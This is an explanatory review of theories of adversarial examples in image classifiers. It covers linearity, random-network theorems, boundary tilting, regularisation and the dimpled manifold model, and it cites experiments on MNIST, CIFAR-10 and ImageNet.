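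A larger image can let a classifier rely on smaller differences between classes, which smaller changes to the image can cancel. In a simple model, every value averages 0.51 in one class and 0.49 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.25, and the classifier adds up all the values. It labels 87% of images correctly with 784 values and 98.7% with 3,072. At either size, changing every value by 0.01, less than three steps out of 255, takes a typical image to the boundary. With ImageNet's 150,528 values, the classifier would reach 98.7% even if the averages were only 0.0014 from the midpoint, and changing each value by a third of a step would then take a typical image to the boundary.

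In this model, extra dimensions allow a classifier to be accurate while relying on differences too faint to see, but they do not by themselves make it more vulnerable. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated, so extra resolution adds less information than the model assumes. Deep networks may still resemble the poorly aligned case. Tanay and Griffin observe that the change that fools GoogLeNet consists mostly of fine, high-frequency patterns, whereas photographs vary mostly smoothly.

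### Linear classifiers without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin also constructed a linear problem in which adversarial examples do not occur. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear SVM on 5,000 images of each class, and it classified new images perfectly. Its weights were near zero on the left and almost equal on the right. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, and has to turn a black half white to make the SVM confidently classify the image as white. A person would then also say that the class had changed.

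This classifier is exactly linear and has 10,000 inputs, so it is a counterexample to the claim in Goodfellow and colleagues' introduction that linearity in many dimensions is sufficient for adversarial examples. By the formula, the aligned change at a budget of 8/255 shifts the score by about 157 times the size of one weight. That is too small to change the class of a typical image, whose score is about 2,500 times the size of one weight. Their weaker statement, that a linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions, still holds. Which problems have them depends on how much the classes differ in the pixels that carry the weights.

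Tanay and Griffin doubt that linear models, even when vulnerable, make the same kind of error as deep networks. The changes that fool logistic regression on threes and sevens are plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues thought a person would not recognise any connection between these changes and the two digits, but Tanay and Griffin found that they look roughly like the average three minus the average seven. The mistake is understandable, since the change resembles the difference between the classes. The changes that fool GoogLeNet, however, are invisible and look like random noise.

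The comparison changes the dataset as well as the model. Deep networks on MNIST also need fairly large changes, and Szegedy and colleagues found that a linear classifier and a small network needed changes of about the same size on that dataset. Part of the difference between logistic regression and GoogLeNet may therefore come from MNIST itself. Tanay and Griffin's criticism of the linear explanation is still reasonable, because the linear argument does not predict how large the change must be on a given dataset. They argue that the boundary is close to the data because it is tilted relative to the data.

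### How linear are networks near an image?

The premise that deep networks are almost linear near the data can be tested by measurement. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) supports it with plots of a convolutional network's predictions around randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. Each plot shows a plane through the input space, spanned by the gradient direction and a random direction perpendicular to it. Within the perturbation budget, the decision boundary looks approximately straight. These plots are a lenient test, because the boundary bends mainly in a few directions and a random direction has only a small component along them.

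*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a stricter test. A ReLU network's scores are piecewise linear, and the test computes where a straight line through input space crosses from one linear region to the next. Images and their adversarial versions made with the fast gradient sign method lay in different regions, and the network was considerably more non-linear in the attack direction than in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption of the linear explanation.

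That conclusion is too strong, because the argument can hold even if an image and its adversarial example lie in different regions. A network's score can stay nearly straight across a hundred regions if the slope changes only slightly from one to the next. Goodfellow and colleagues' own plot showed several segments. But the result does contradict the idea that attacks exploit unusually linear directions, and in the same experiments, more robust networks were more linear.

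Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, consider local linearity insufficient to explain adversarial examples in practice, because some examples violate it and less linear classifiers are no more robust. Evidence from shallow models is harder to interpret. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) cites Tabacof and Valle's finding that shallow classifiers are more susceptible than deep ones as evidence against the linear explanation. But if the shallow classifiers are linear, the explanation would predict this finding.

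### Linearity and steepness

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity, yet adversarial training makes networks more linear near the images. The two claims are compatible because a linear function has a constant slope, which can be small. Reducing every weight from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the shift εmn from 0.92 to 0.092 and leaves the function just as linear. If the image's score is still 0.5, perhaps because the classifier now relies on clues that differ more between the classes, the attack fails.

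Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure departure from linearity by

γ(ε, x) = the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ · ∇loss(x) |,

which is the largest error of a straight-line prediction of the loss within the budget. For every change δ within the budget, they show that

| loss(x + δ) − loss(x) | ≤ | δ · ∇loss(x) | + γ(ε, x).

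The first term on the right represents steepness and the second non-linearity. An attack can raise the loss substantially only if at least one of them is large, so both must be small to guarantee that the network is robust at x. If the function is linear but steep, the whole increase in loss comes from the first term.

Their measurements show why non-linearity alone offers no protection. They adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, varied the number of gradient steps in the training attack, and then tested the networks with a much stronger attack.

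| Steps in the training attack | Typical γ on training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

Training against attacks of only one or two steps produced a jagged loss surface on which the gradient was misleading. These weak attacks failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. Longer attacks followed the gradient as it changed across the surface, so the network could reduce the training loss only by becoming more robust.

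Qin and colleagues then penalised γ and the steepness term directly instead of training on adversarial examples. On a WideResNet-40-8, this gave 52.81% robust accuracy, against 49.79% for adversarial training and 45.51% for the curvature penalty CURE. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, it gave 47.0% against 39.7% for adversarial training, measured on 1,000 test images. It also cut the training time from 36 hours to 7. Penalising γ alone gave 44.50% on CIFAR-10, even with only two steps of search for the worst departure from linearity. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses a similar penalty to keep training with attacks that need little computation from failing as in the first two rows.

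Linearity itself does not make networks robust. Like the curvature that CURE penalises, γ describes the loss and not the class scores, so even a linear classifier has a high γ if it is steep. For example, if a two-class linear classifier gives an image a score of 0.5 and ε = 0.03, reducing the weights from 0.01 to 0.001 while keeping the same score lowers γ from about 0.10 to about 0.001, although the scores are linear in both cases.

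Qin and colleagues prove a related result for the usual loss. Apart from an approximation error, the steepness term is at most √(2γ/p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. When p is close to 1, reducing γ also forces the steepness down. Their penalty on γ therefore acts on both terms, so its success does not show that the scores had been too non-linear.

Adversarial training of a linear classifier isolates the role of steepness, because the trained classifier is still linear and any gain in robustness must come from different weights. Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that this training amounts to subtracting εmn from the score of the correct class before computing the loss. A deep network can also gain robustness by being almost flat around each image and changing its scores in the space between the classes. It is then nearly linear close to the images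 but strongly non-linear over longer distances, which a linear classifier cannot be.

### Controlled tests

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) tried to test linearity by changing one factor at a time. They trained fully connected MNIST networks with two hidden layers and different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. The accuracy curves crossed repeatedly as the perturbation size ε grew, so no amount of weight decay consistently produced the most robust network. Only the networks' confidence in their answers differed clearly. The researchers concluded that linearity contributes to confident errors, but that this test does not show that it causes the loss of accuracy.

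The test varies how steep the scores are, not how linear the network is. Weight decay shrinks the weights, but a ReLU network remains piecewise linear whatever their size. Smaller scores lower the network's confidence without necessarily changing the labels it predicts, which may be why the confidence curves separated and the accuracy curves did not.

Another experiment removed the requirement that the class probabilities add up to one. Confidence under attack fell. Accuracy declined more slowly than in the ordinary network up to about ε = 0.1, but dropped lower at larger ε. A further experiment combined this change with a non-linear last layer, which compares the network's features with learned patterns and gives a high score only to close matches. These networks kept more of their accuracy under attack and became less confident as the attack grew stronger, with or without convolutional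 layers.

Of their tests, this one supports the linear explanation most directly, but it changes two things at once and uses only a one-step attack. If the score is almost flat away from the learned patterns, such an attack may have no useful gradient to follow. The first rows of Qin and colleagues' table show how badly misleading its results can then be, so the finding needs to be confirmed with stronger attacks.

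Li, Fan and colleagues also varied the data while keeping the network design fixed, training ResNet-50 networks on three sets of images with 11 classes each. In the first set, each class had random pixel values from its own narrow band of brightness. The second used ordinary ImageNet classes. In the third, the classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same pictures, so images of different classes were often closer together than images of the same class. The network trained on the brightness bands was the most robust, and the one trained on styles was the least. Making the bands overlap reduced robustness. As with Tanay and Griffin's half-noise images, vulnerability depended on how far apart the classes were relative to the variation within them.

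Two smaller experiments also concerned the data, and their results do not follow from linearity alone. MNIST networks became less robust as the number of digits to distinguish rose from two to ten, even with the total number of training images fixed. On CIFAR-10, removing the training images that ten shallow networks had all misclassified improved accuracy under attack but slightly lowered clean accuracy. The control was removing the same number of images at random.

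*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) tests whether conclusions about linear models carry over to networks. It uses artificial data whose true labels follow a known rule, so it can count only the attacks that change the classifier's answer but not the true label. In the theory for linear classifiers, greater overparameterisation makes such attacks succeed on a larger share of correctly classified inputs. The overall error under these attacks still falls, because the classifier makes fewer mistakes on unaltered inputs. A ReLU network with 256 hidden units, trained on the same data, followed the same pattern. Linear models can therefore be a reasonable guide to a network's behaviour, at least when the network is small and the data follow a linear rule.

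## Convolutional networks with random weights, and what convolution contributes

A network with random weights has not been trained on any images, so it has no learned features and cannot have overfitted. If its decision boundary still passes close to most images, the cause must be the architecture, the way the weights are drawn, or the number of dimensions.

Since 2020, researchers have proved that the decision boundary passes close to most images in many kinds of random network. They study networks with a single output f(x), whose sign is the predicted class. They fix an image x, draw the weights at random, and work out how far x has to move before the sign flips. These theorems are about distance to the boundary, not adversarial examples in the full sense, because a random network has not learned to classify images correctly.

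### A random plane

The simplest case is a linear function f(x) = w · x with d random Gaussian weights. If each weight has variance 1/d and the image x has length √d, the output is a standard normal number and the gradient, w, has a length of about 1. The distance from x to the boundary, |f(x)|/‖w‖, is therefore also about 1, which is only 1/√d of the image's length. Rescaling the weights doesn't change this distance. The boundary is a plane through the origin perpendicular to w, and in many dimensions a random w is almost perpendicular to x, so x lies almost in the plane.

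If the pixel values of an image have a root-mean-square of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the image has length 0.5√d, and a random plane typically passes at an l2 distance of about 0.5 from it. Half of all random planes pass within 0.34. These distances don't depend on resolution, but the change per pixel gets smaller as resolution increases. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by 2.3 steps out of 255 in a CIFAR-10 image and by a third of a step in an ImageNet image.

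### Fully connected networks

The theorems extend this calculation to networks with hidden layers. The earliest concern fully connected networks, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the units in the previous layer. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, assumed that each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that, for most random weights, following the gradient in tiny steps flips the output's sign within a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

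Daniely and Schacham's proof shows that the gradient cannot vanish as the input moves a short distance from x. Such a move switches off very few of the ReLU units that were clearly active at x, and the rest pass on enough signal to keep the gradient above a fixed length, while the output starts out small. Their theorem makes assumptions about the network and holds for any distribution of images, even one on which some other classifier would be robust. This differs from theorems such as Shafahi's, which apply to every classifier but depend on how the images are distributed.

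Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one gradient step is enough to change the classification in random networks with one hidden layer. For an image of length √d and a smooth activation function, the second derivatives of the output are of order 1/√d. The gradient therefore hardly changes over any distance much shorter than √d, and a step of roughly constant length reaches the boundary. This confirms the argument from linearity for random networks and explains why gradient attacks find the boundary so easily. For ReLU networks, they add that a single direction, the same for every image, would also work, so even an untrained network can have universal perturbations.

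Another experiment tested 100 random networks with 100 random inputs each. In networks with one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, a step along the gradient flipped the output's sign every time. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way once they were large enough.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved the result for ReLU networks of any fixed depth, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. They also found an exception for random networks with at least d³ layers, if the layers are wide enough. The output of such a network is almost constant, with the same sign, across all inputs of a given length.

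The exception arises because each random ReLU layer makes different inputs more alike. If the angle between two inputs is θ, the cosine of the angle after one wide layer is about

(sin θ)/π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ.

For two perpendicular inputs, the cosine of the angle between their representations rises from 0 to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. After enough layers, the network represents all inputs almost identically, so it has no adversarial examples but also cannot tell any two images apart.

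Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the limit on width and allowed almost any activation function. Because the gradient depends on the same random weights as the output, they split the first layer's weights into the part that acts on x and the part perpendicular to x. The slopes of the hidden units depend only on the part that acts on x, so the perpendicular part is still independent random noise. The gradient is therefore almost pure Gaussian noise, with only a tiny component along x. They also show that the network is nearly linear along the gradient, which is enough for the attack to work.

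### Sharing the weights

A convolutional layer has far fewer random weights than a fully connected one. A fully connected layer that maps a CIFAR-10 image to 64 channels at 1,024 positions would have about 201 million independent weights, while a convolutional layer with 3-by-3 filters has 1,728. Proofs that assume all the weights are independent do not carry over directly to convolutional layers.

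Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, avoided the problem with a symmetry. He treats the image as a list of m channel values at each position and applies the same rotation to the channel values everywhere. A random first layer is as likely as any rotated copy of itself, so the network is as likely to label x positive as any rotated version of x. If the activation function is odd, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z), exactly half of the rotated versions fall on each side of the boundary. In many dimensions, any set that contains half of all rotations lies close to almost every other rotation. With probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32), the boundary is therefore within

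τ‖x‖/√(m − 2)

of x. For odd activation functions, the layers after the first can have any width and number. A similar theorem covers ReLU networks of fixed depth.

This bound is weak because m is the number of channels rather than pixels. τ must be about 6.7 for the probability to reach one half, and the bound is then smaller than the image's norm only if there are more than 46 channels. The bound is tighter for inputs that vary a lot from position to position, but a colour photograph has only three channels, too few for the theorem to be informative. The proof also doesn't show how to find the nearby input.

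### One gradient step in a convolutional network

In their February 2026 preprint, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel reduced the distance to the order of ‖x‖/√d, where d is again the number of values in the image. Their network has a fixed number of convolutional layers on a grid whose edges wrap around, followed by one fully connected layer. They prove that with probability at least 95%, a single gradient step of bounded length flips the sign of the network's output.

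The proof first shows that the output is very likely to be smaller than some constant a. This holds because the average squared value of a unit grows by at most a fixed factor from one layer to the next, and the weights in the last layer have variance one over the number of inputs to that layer.

The gradient's length must also be at least some constant C. When a vector in any fixed direction in the input space is passed through the network, each layer multiplies its squared length by a random factor that is very unlikely to fall below a fixed fraction. To ensure this, the proof assumes that for every z, the activation function has a reasonable slope at z or at −z. Random weights make both signs equally likely, so enough units have a reasonable slope.

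Finally, the gradient must not change much within a distance of 2a/C from the image. The proof bounds the change by the product of three quantities: the largest influence of any single unit on the output, the largest factor by which a layer can lengthen its input, and the change in the units' slopes. As the number of positions grows, the first shrinks towards zero while the other two stay bounded, so for a large enough image the gradient changes by at most C/3.

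The output's sign then has to flip. Suppose the output starts at a, its highest possible value. A step of length at most 2a/C would lower it by 2a if the gradient stayed constant. Since the gradient keeps at least two thirds of its effect along the whole step, the output falls by at least 4a/3 and ends at −a/3 or lower.

The hardest part is bounding how much a convolutional layer can lengthen its input. The layer multiplies the input's length by a factor between the smallest and largest singular values of its weight matrix, which repeats the same few weights at every position. Daniely and Mehalel split the input into waves of different frequencies. A convolution adds up weighted, shifted copies of its input, and shifting a wave doesn't change its frequency, so the layer doesn't mix frequencies. The large weight matrix therefore splits into small blocks with at most 2m input dimensions each,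 where m is the number of channels.

Standard results on random matrices imply that the chance of a given block having a singular value outside a fixed range is at most 1% divided by the number of positions. There is one block for each frequency, and there are as many frequencies as positions, so the chance that any block has a singular value outside the range is at most 1%.

The table compares the theorems. All distances leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

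| Theorem | Network | Activation function | Widths | Distance | How to find the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, fixed depth | ReLU | Each layer much narrower than the last | ‖x‖/√d | Many tiny gradient steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Fully connected, one hidden layer | Smooth or ReLU | Less than exponential in d; for ReLU, also wider than the input | ‖x‖/√d | One gradient step |
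| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, fixed depth | ReLU | No exponential gaps between layers | ‖x‖/√d | One gradient step |
| Montanari and Wu | Fully connected | Almost any | No upper limit | Just above ‖x‖/√d | One gradient step |
| Daniely | Convolutional | ReLU or odd | No upper limit | ‖x‖/√m | No method |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, fixed depth | Smooth, not ReLU | Few increases in channels | ‖x‖/√d | One gradient step |

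### How far the 2026 theorem reaches

The theorem's assumptions exclude most networks in use. The activation function must have a continuous second derivative, so the theorem covers smooth versions of ReLU but not ReLU itself, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that a similar proof would work for it. The number of channels must not grow much from one layer to the next, and every layer, including the input, must have at least on the order of log n channels, where n is the number of positions. An ordinary image classifier breaks both channel requirements in its first layer, which turns three colour channels into 64 or more.

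The constants are also very loose. For a network with three convolutional layers and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, shifted to be zero at zero, the explicit bounds in the proof guarantee a sign flip within a distance of about 1.2 million. The CIFAR-10 cube is only 55 across from corner to corner. The theorem therefore establishes how the distance grows with image size, but the estimate of 0.5 for a typical photograph holds only up to an unknown constant.

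Despite these gaps, the theorems show that sharing weights across positions does not by itself move a random network's decision boundary farther from the data. The distance from the data to the boundary of a random convolutional network is of the same order as for a random fully connected network or a random plane.

### What survives training

Training changes the weights, so none of these theorems applies to a trained classifier. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear and are vulnerable for the same reason. In a small test, Daniely and Schacham trained fully connected networks of 2 to 8 layers to tell even from odd MNIST digits, with each image scaled to a vector length of 28. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example a few units away, whereas a random plane would be about 1 unit away.

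Photographs allow a similar comparison. Paiton and colleagues found that a change of length 0.1 was enough to fool a standard ResNet-50 on about half of the CIFAR-10 images it had classified correctly. The median distance from an image to a random plane is 0.34, or about 0.17 after subtracting the average pixel value, as most training code does. Standard training therefore puts most images on the correct side of the boundary, but no further from it than they would be from a random plane. The comparison is rough because a network with ten classes has nine boundaries around each image, and a change only has to cross the nearest one.

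Similar distances to the boundary in random and trained networks do not prove a common cause. Standard training optimizes for correct labels on the training images, not for distance, so it puts little pressure on the network to move the boundary away from those images. But training also builds a new function, and the features it learns may bring the boundary close for a different reason. Adversarial training usually starts from the same kind of random weights and moves the boundary much further away, so the initial closeness is not permanent.

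A more specific prediction, which can be tested, is that random networks should become more vulnerable to a fixed change per pixel as images grow. The gradient of the random linear function has length 1 whatever the dimension d, and the absolute values of its d entries sum to about 0.8√d. An attacker who may change every value by ε can therefore shift the output by about 44ε for a CIFAR-10 image and 310ε for an ImageNet image, although typical outputs are equally large for both.

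Carl-Johann Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved in 2018 that this growth with √d holds at the start of training for many standard architectures, including convolutional ones. They also trained networks on images of different sizes and found that the dependence persisted after standard and adversarial training, though stronger regularisation weakened it.

Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers did not become more vulnerable on enlarged digits, because their trained weights matched the images. Random weights do not match the images, and since deep networks remain more vulnerable on larger images even after training, their trained weights may also match the images only partly.

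### Convolution and high frequencies

The perturbations that fool convolutional networks often consist of fine, high-frequency patterns. Daniely and Mehalel's decomposition can be used to show that random convolutions do not favour such patterns. The weights at different filter positions in a random layer are independent, so the layer amplifies every frequency equally on average, whatever the size of its filters.

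A change spread evenly over all frequencies still looks like fine noise, because most of the available frequencies are high. In a 32 by 32 pixel image, patterns with more than eight cycles across the image in at least one direction account for about 72% of the change's squared length. The gradient of a fully connected network with random weights is also close to pure noise, so convolution adds nothing distinctive before training, and any special preference for high frequencies has to develop during training.

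Josue Ortega Caro and colleagues argued in 2020 that small filters cause such a preference. A filter that covers only a few pixels cannot respond only to a narrow band of frequencies. For example, averaging three neighbouring pixels removes fine detail only crudely and still passes the finest possible stripes at a third of their strength. A filter as wide as the image could remove them completely.

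Researchers compared linear and non-linear architectures with and without local convolutions, examining both the learned features and the perturbations that fooled each network. Using larger filters or replacing convolutions altogether made the perturbations less concentrated in high frequencies, but neither change made the networks much less susceptible to attack. Local convolution therefore seems to affect what adversarial perturbations look like more than whether small ones exist.

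### Vision transformers

The alternatives that Caro and colleagues tested included the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. Early comparisons suggested that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, but the two had usually been trained differently.

Yutong Bai and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2021 with a convolutional ResNet-50 and a transformer of similar size. When the ResNet-50 was trained with the transformer's methods, it was about as robust to adversarial attacks as the transformer. The transformer still did better on images from unfamiliar sources, which is a different kind of robustness. These results agree with the theorems on random networks in one respect, since a network does not need convolutions to have a decision boundary close to its images.

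## Boundaries that tilt along directions in which the data barely vary

A random boundary passes close to most images because it has not been fitted to them, but this does not explain why a trained boundary, which separates the classes, is also close to them. Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016 that a boundary can cross the data manifold in the right place, between the classes, and still lie close to the manifold everywhere else, where no training or test image would reveal it.

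### A worked example

Suppose an image has only two values, x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>. x<sub>1</sub> is 1 in one class and −1 in the other. In both classes, x<sub>2</sub> varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01. A linear classifier computes the score x<sub>1</sub> + k·x<sub>2</sub> and picks the class by its sign. A typical image is 1/√(1 + k²) from the boundary.

| k | Error rate | Boundary distance | Tilt of the boundary |
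|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 0° |
| 10 | practically 0% | 0.10 | 84.3° |
| 30 | 0.04% | 0.033 | 88.1° |
| 100 | 16% | 0.01 | 89.4° |

Raising k from 0 to 10 leaves the accuracy essentially unchanged, because an error would require x<sub>2</sub> to be ten standard deviations from its average. But it brings the boundary ten times closer. The shortest change that reaches the boundary takes an image from (1, 0) to about (0.99, −0.10), which barely alters the value that defines the class but puts x<sub>2</sub> far outside its usual range.

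Tanay and Griffin calculated how many labels change when a boundary tilts through normally distributed data. If the variance along the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary, tilting from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels. If the data do not vary in that direction, tilting the boundary to any angle below 90° changes no labels.

### Adversarial strength

Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt against the nearest-centroid classifier, which gives an image the label of the class whose average image is closer. Its boundary lies halfway between the two averages, i and j, at right angles to the line that joins them. For any other linear boundary, let m(i) be the mirror image of i, which lies equally far from the boundary on the other side. The adversarial strength is

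arctan( ‖j − m(i)‖ / ‖i − m(i)‖ ).

For the nearest-centroid classifier, the mirror image of i is j, so the strength is zero. The strength approaches 90° as the boundary gets closer to i. If the boundary passes midway between the averages, the strength equals the angle between the classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier. In the worked example with k = 10, the mirror image of (1, 0) is about (0.98, −0.20). This point is 0.2 from (1, 0) and 1.99 from (−1, 0), which gives a strength of 84.3°, the same as the tilt in the table.

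Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, turn the angle δ into a distance. With equally large classes, the average distance from the training images to the boundary, counted as negative for misclassified images, is

½ ‖j − i‖ cos δ.

A boundary can therefore be close to an image because it is tilted or because the class averages are close together. In the earlier example of two classes whose values average 0.51 and 0.49, classifying by the sum of all the values is the nearest-centroid rule. Its strength is zero, yet its boundary is close to a typical image. Tilting can thus produce adversarial examples but is not necessary for them, and Tanay and Griffin accept that even the nearest-centroid classifier can have them.

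### Overfitting and regularisation in linear classifiers

Nothing in the worked example causes training to tilt the boundary, but a noisy training image can. Suppose the training set includes an image of the positive class at (−0.2, 0.03). With k = 0 the classifier gets it wrong, but with k = 10 its score is −0.2 + 0.3, or 0.1, and the classifier labels every training image correctly. It has overfitted by using an accidental value of x<sub>2</sub> to fit one odd image, and the boundary now lies close to all the ordinary images.

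Regularisation is any addition to training meant to reduce overfitting. L2 regularisation penalises the sum of the squared weights. An SVM's loss penalises any image that scores below 1 on the correct side. At k = 10, the odd image reaches that score only with weights of 10 and 100, whose squares sum to 10,100. Weights of 1 and 0, whose squares sum to 1, are enough for the other images. With enough regularisation, the SVM therefore misclassifies the odd image and its boundary stays upright.

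Tanay and Griffin tested this on their half-noise images, in which the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so that no classifier could have an expected error below 2.5%, and trained one SVM with regularisation and one without. They also trained SVMs on MNIST threes and sevens at seven levels of regularisation, and with the pixels preprocessed in two common ways.

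| Linear SVM | Angle to nearest-centroid classifier | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Half-noise images, regularised | 2.9° | 2.2% on training images |
| Half-noise images, unregularised | 87.3° | 0% on training images |
| Threes and sevens, strongest regularisation | 4.3° | not the lowest on test images |
| Threes and sevens, weakest regularisation | 82.8° | near 0% on training images, raised on test images |
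| Threes and sevens, each pixel rescaled | 85.5° | 1.2% on test images |
| Threes and sevens, whitened | 90.0° | 1.5% on test images |

The unregularised SVM on half-noise images was linear, yet its adversarial examples looked like a deep network's, with fine-grained changes that were barely visible and meaningless to a person. On the digits, test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. With less regularisation, the weights shifted towards directions in which the training images vary little, training error approached zero and test error rose. Tanay and Griffin concluded that the strongest adversarial examples are symptoms of overfitting, and that proper regularisation prevents them.

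The SVMs in the last two rows of the table do not fit that conclusion. Tanay and Griffin chose the regularisation that gave the best performance, and these SVMs were slightly more accurate than those trained without preprocessing. By the usual measure they were not overfitted, but they were tilted further than any SVM trained on the raw pixels. Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. In the worked example this means dividing x<sub>2</sub> by 0.01, after which a weight of 0.1 has the same effect as k = 10 did before, and the penalty on it falls from 100 to 0.01. The whitened SVM relied on directions that contained little more than rounding errors, and a change of length 10<sup>−18</sup> was enough to fool it.

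Regularisation therefore controls the tilt only if the penalty applies to the pixels themselves. When it does, it trades off reducing errors against increasing the average distance to the boundary, as the 2018 article explains. The score is the length of the weight vector times the distance to the boundary. If this vector is long, only misclassified images contribute much to the loss, so training mainly reduces errors. If it is short, every image contributes, and training mainly increases the average distance. Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs on every pair of MNIST digits at 81 levels of regularisation and found that the two goals conflict. Weak regularisation gave the lowest training error, and strong regularisation gave the largest average distance.

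### Does weight decay straighten deep networks?

Tanay and Griffin suggested in 2016 that overfitting causes a non-linear form of tilting in deep networks. Their main reason was that the noise that fools GoogLeNet resembles the noise that fools an overfitted SVM. This resemblance is weak evidence, because the gradient of an untrained network also looks like noise.

Tanay and Griffin tested the idea in their 2018 article by training two copies of LeNet on MNIST with different weight decay, the form that the L2 penalty takes in gradient descent. The copy with a coefficient of 0.1 had a test error of 1.2%, nearly equal to its training error, and the copy with 0.0001 had a test error of 1.6%. They then attacked both networks on one random example of each digit. The changes needed to fool the strongly regularised network were larger and made more sense to a person.

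In this small network, less overfitting went together with weaker adversarial examples. But ten digits are too few to measure robustness, and strong weight decay changes the scale of the weights as well as the degree of overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues had been less successful on MNIST with a penalty on the absolute size of the first-layer weights. A coefficient of 0.0025 left their maxout network with more than 5% training error, and smaller coefficients brought no benefit.

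Tanay and Griffin acknowledge that weight decay seems to help less as models become more non-linear. This may be because each layer of a deep network rescales its inputs before the next layer weights them, much as whitening does, so small weights in a late layer can still produce a steep response to a faint pattern in the pixels.

### The dimpled manifold model

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) takes the idea further. It proposes that the boundary runs along the data manifold almost everywhere, rather than crossing it at a tilt. Shallow dimples bend the boundary to one side of the images of one class and to the opposite side of the images of the others.

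"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" compares training to hammering a sheet of metal. Wherever the initial boundary lies above or below the image manifold, it misclassifies the images of one class. Each training step pushes the boundary towards those images and leaves it in place near the others. The boundary quickly comes close to the manifold (the clinging phase) and then bends slowly around individual groups of images (the dimpling phase). If the network's scores change steeply at right angles to the manifold, shallow dimples are enough to classify the images correctly, but the same steepness lets an attacker cross the boundary with a tiny change to an image.

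Shamir and colleagues could see the process in two and three dimensions, where they trained a network with one hidden layer on points along a line in a square and on points in a flat sheet inside a cube. In both cases the boundary approached the data within a few passes through the training set and formed dimples later. For CIFAR-10 they could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary of a ResNet-50. This distance was small at the start, fell during the first few passes, and then fluctuated without declining further.

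That curve fits the model, but it would look much the same if the network had begun to rely on finer patterns. For a more direct test, Shamir and colleagues estimated the directions of the manifold with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct the image from it. They counted the directions in which the reconstruction moves when the code changes as on-manifold. They then attacked classifiers in three ways: without restrictions, with only on-manifold changes, and with only off-manifold changes.

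| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the estimated manifold | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| Length of on-manifold attack, relative to unrestricted | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Length of off-manifold attack, relative to unrestricted | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Unrestricted change, relative to its on-manifold part | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| The same ratio for a random vector | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

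An attacker who can make only off-manifold changes is hardly hindered, but one who can make only on-manifold changes needs a change four to six times as large. On-manifold changes to MNIST and CIFAR-10 images were meaningful, such as opening the loops of an 8 to make a 2, or turning the grass around an airplane blue to make a ship. Off-manifold changes looked like faint noise around the object.

The last row of the table weakens the case for the model. Most directions in the input space are off-manifold, so a random vector is also nearly perpendicular to the manifold. The adversarial changes were more perpendicular than a random vector only on CIFAR-10. On MNIST and ImageNet, they had a larger on-manifold part. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST differs because a linear classifier can classify it well, but this does not explain ImageNet. The attack lengths add little independent evidence,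 because they are close to what a locally flat boundary would produce given the ratios in the fourth row. A boundary with no special relation to the manifold could have given broadly similar results.

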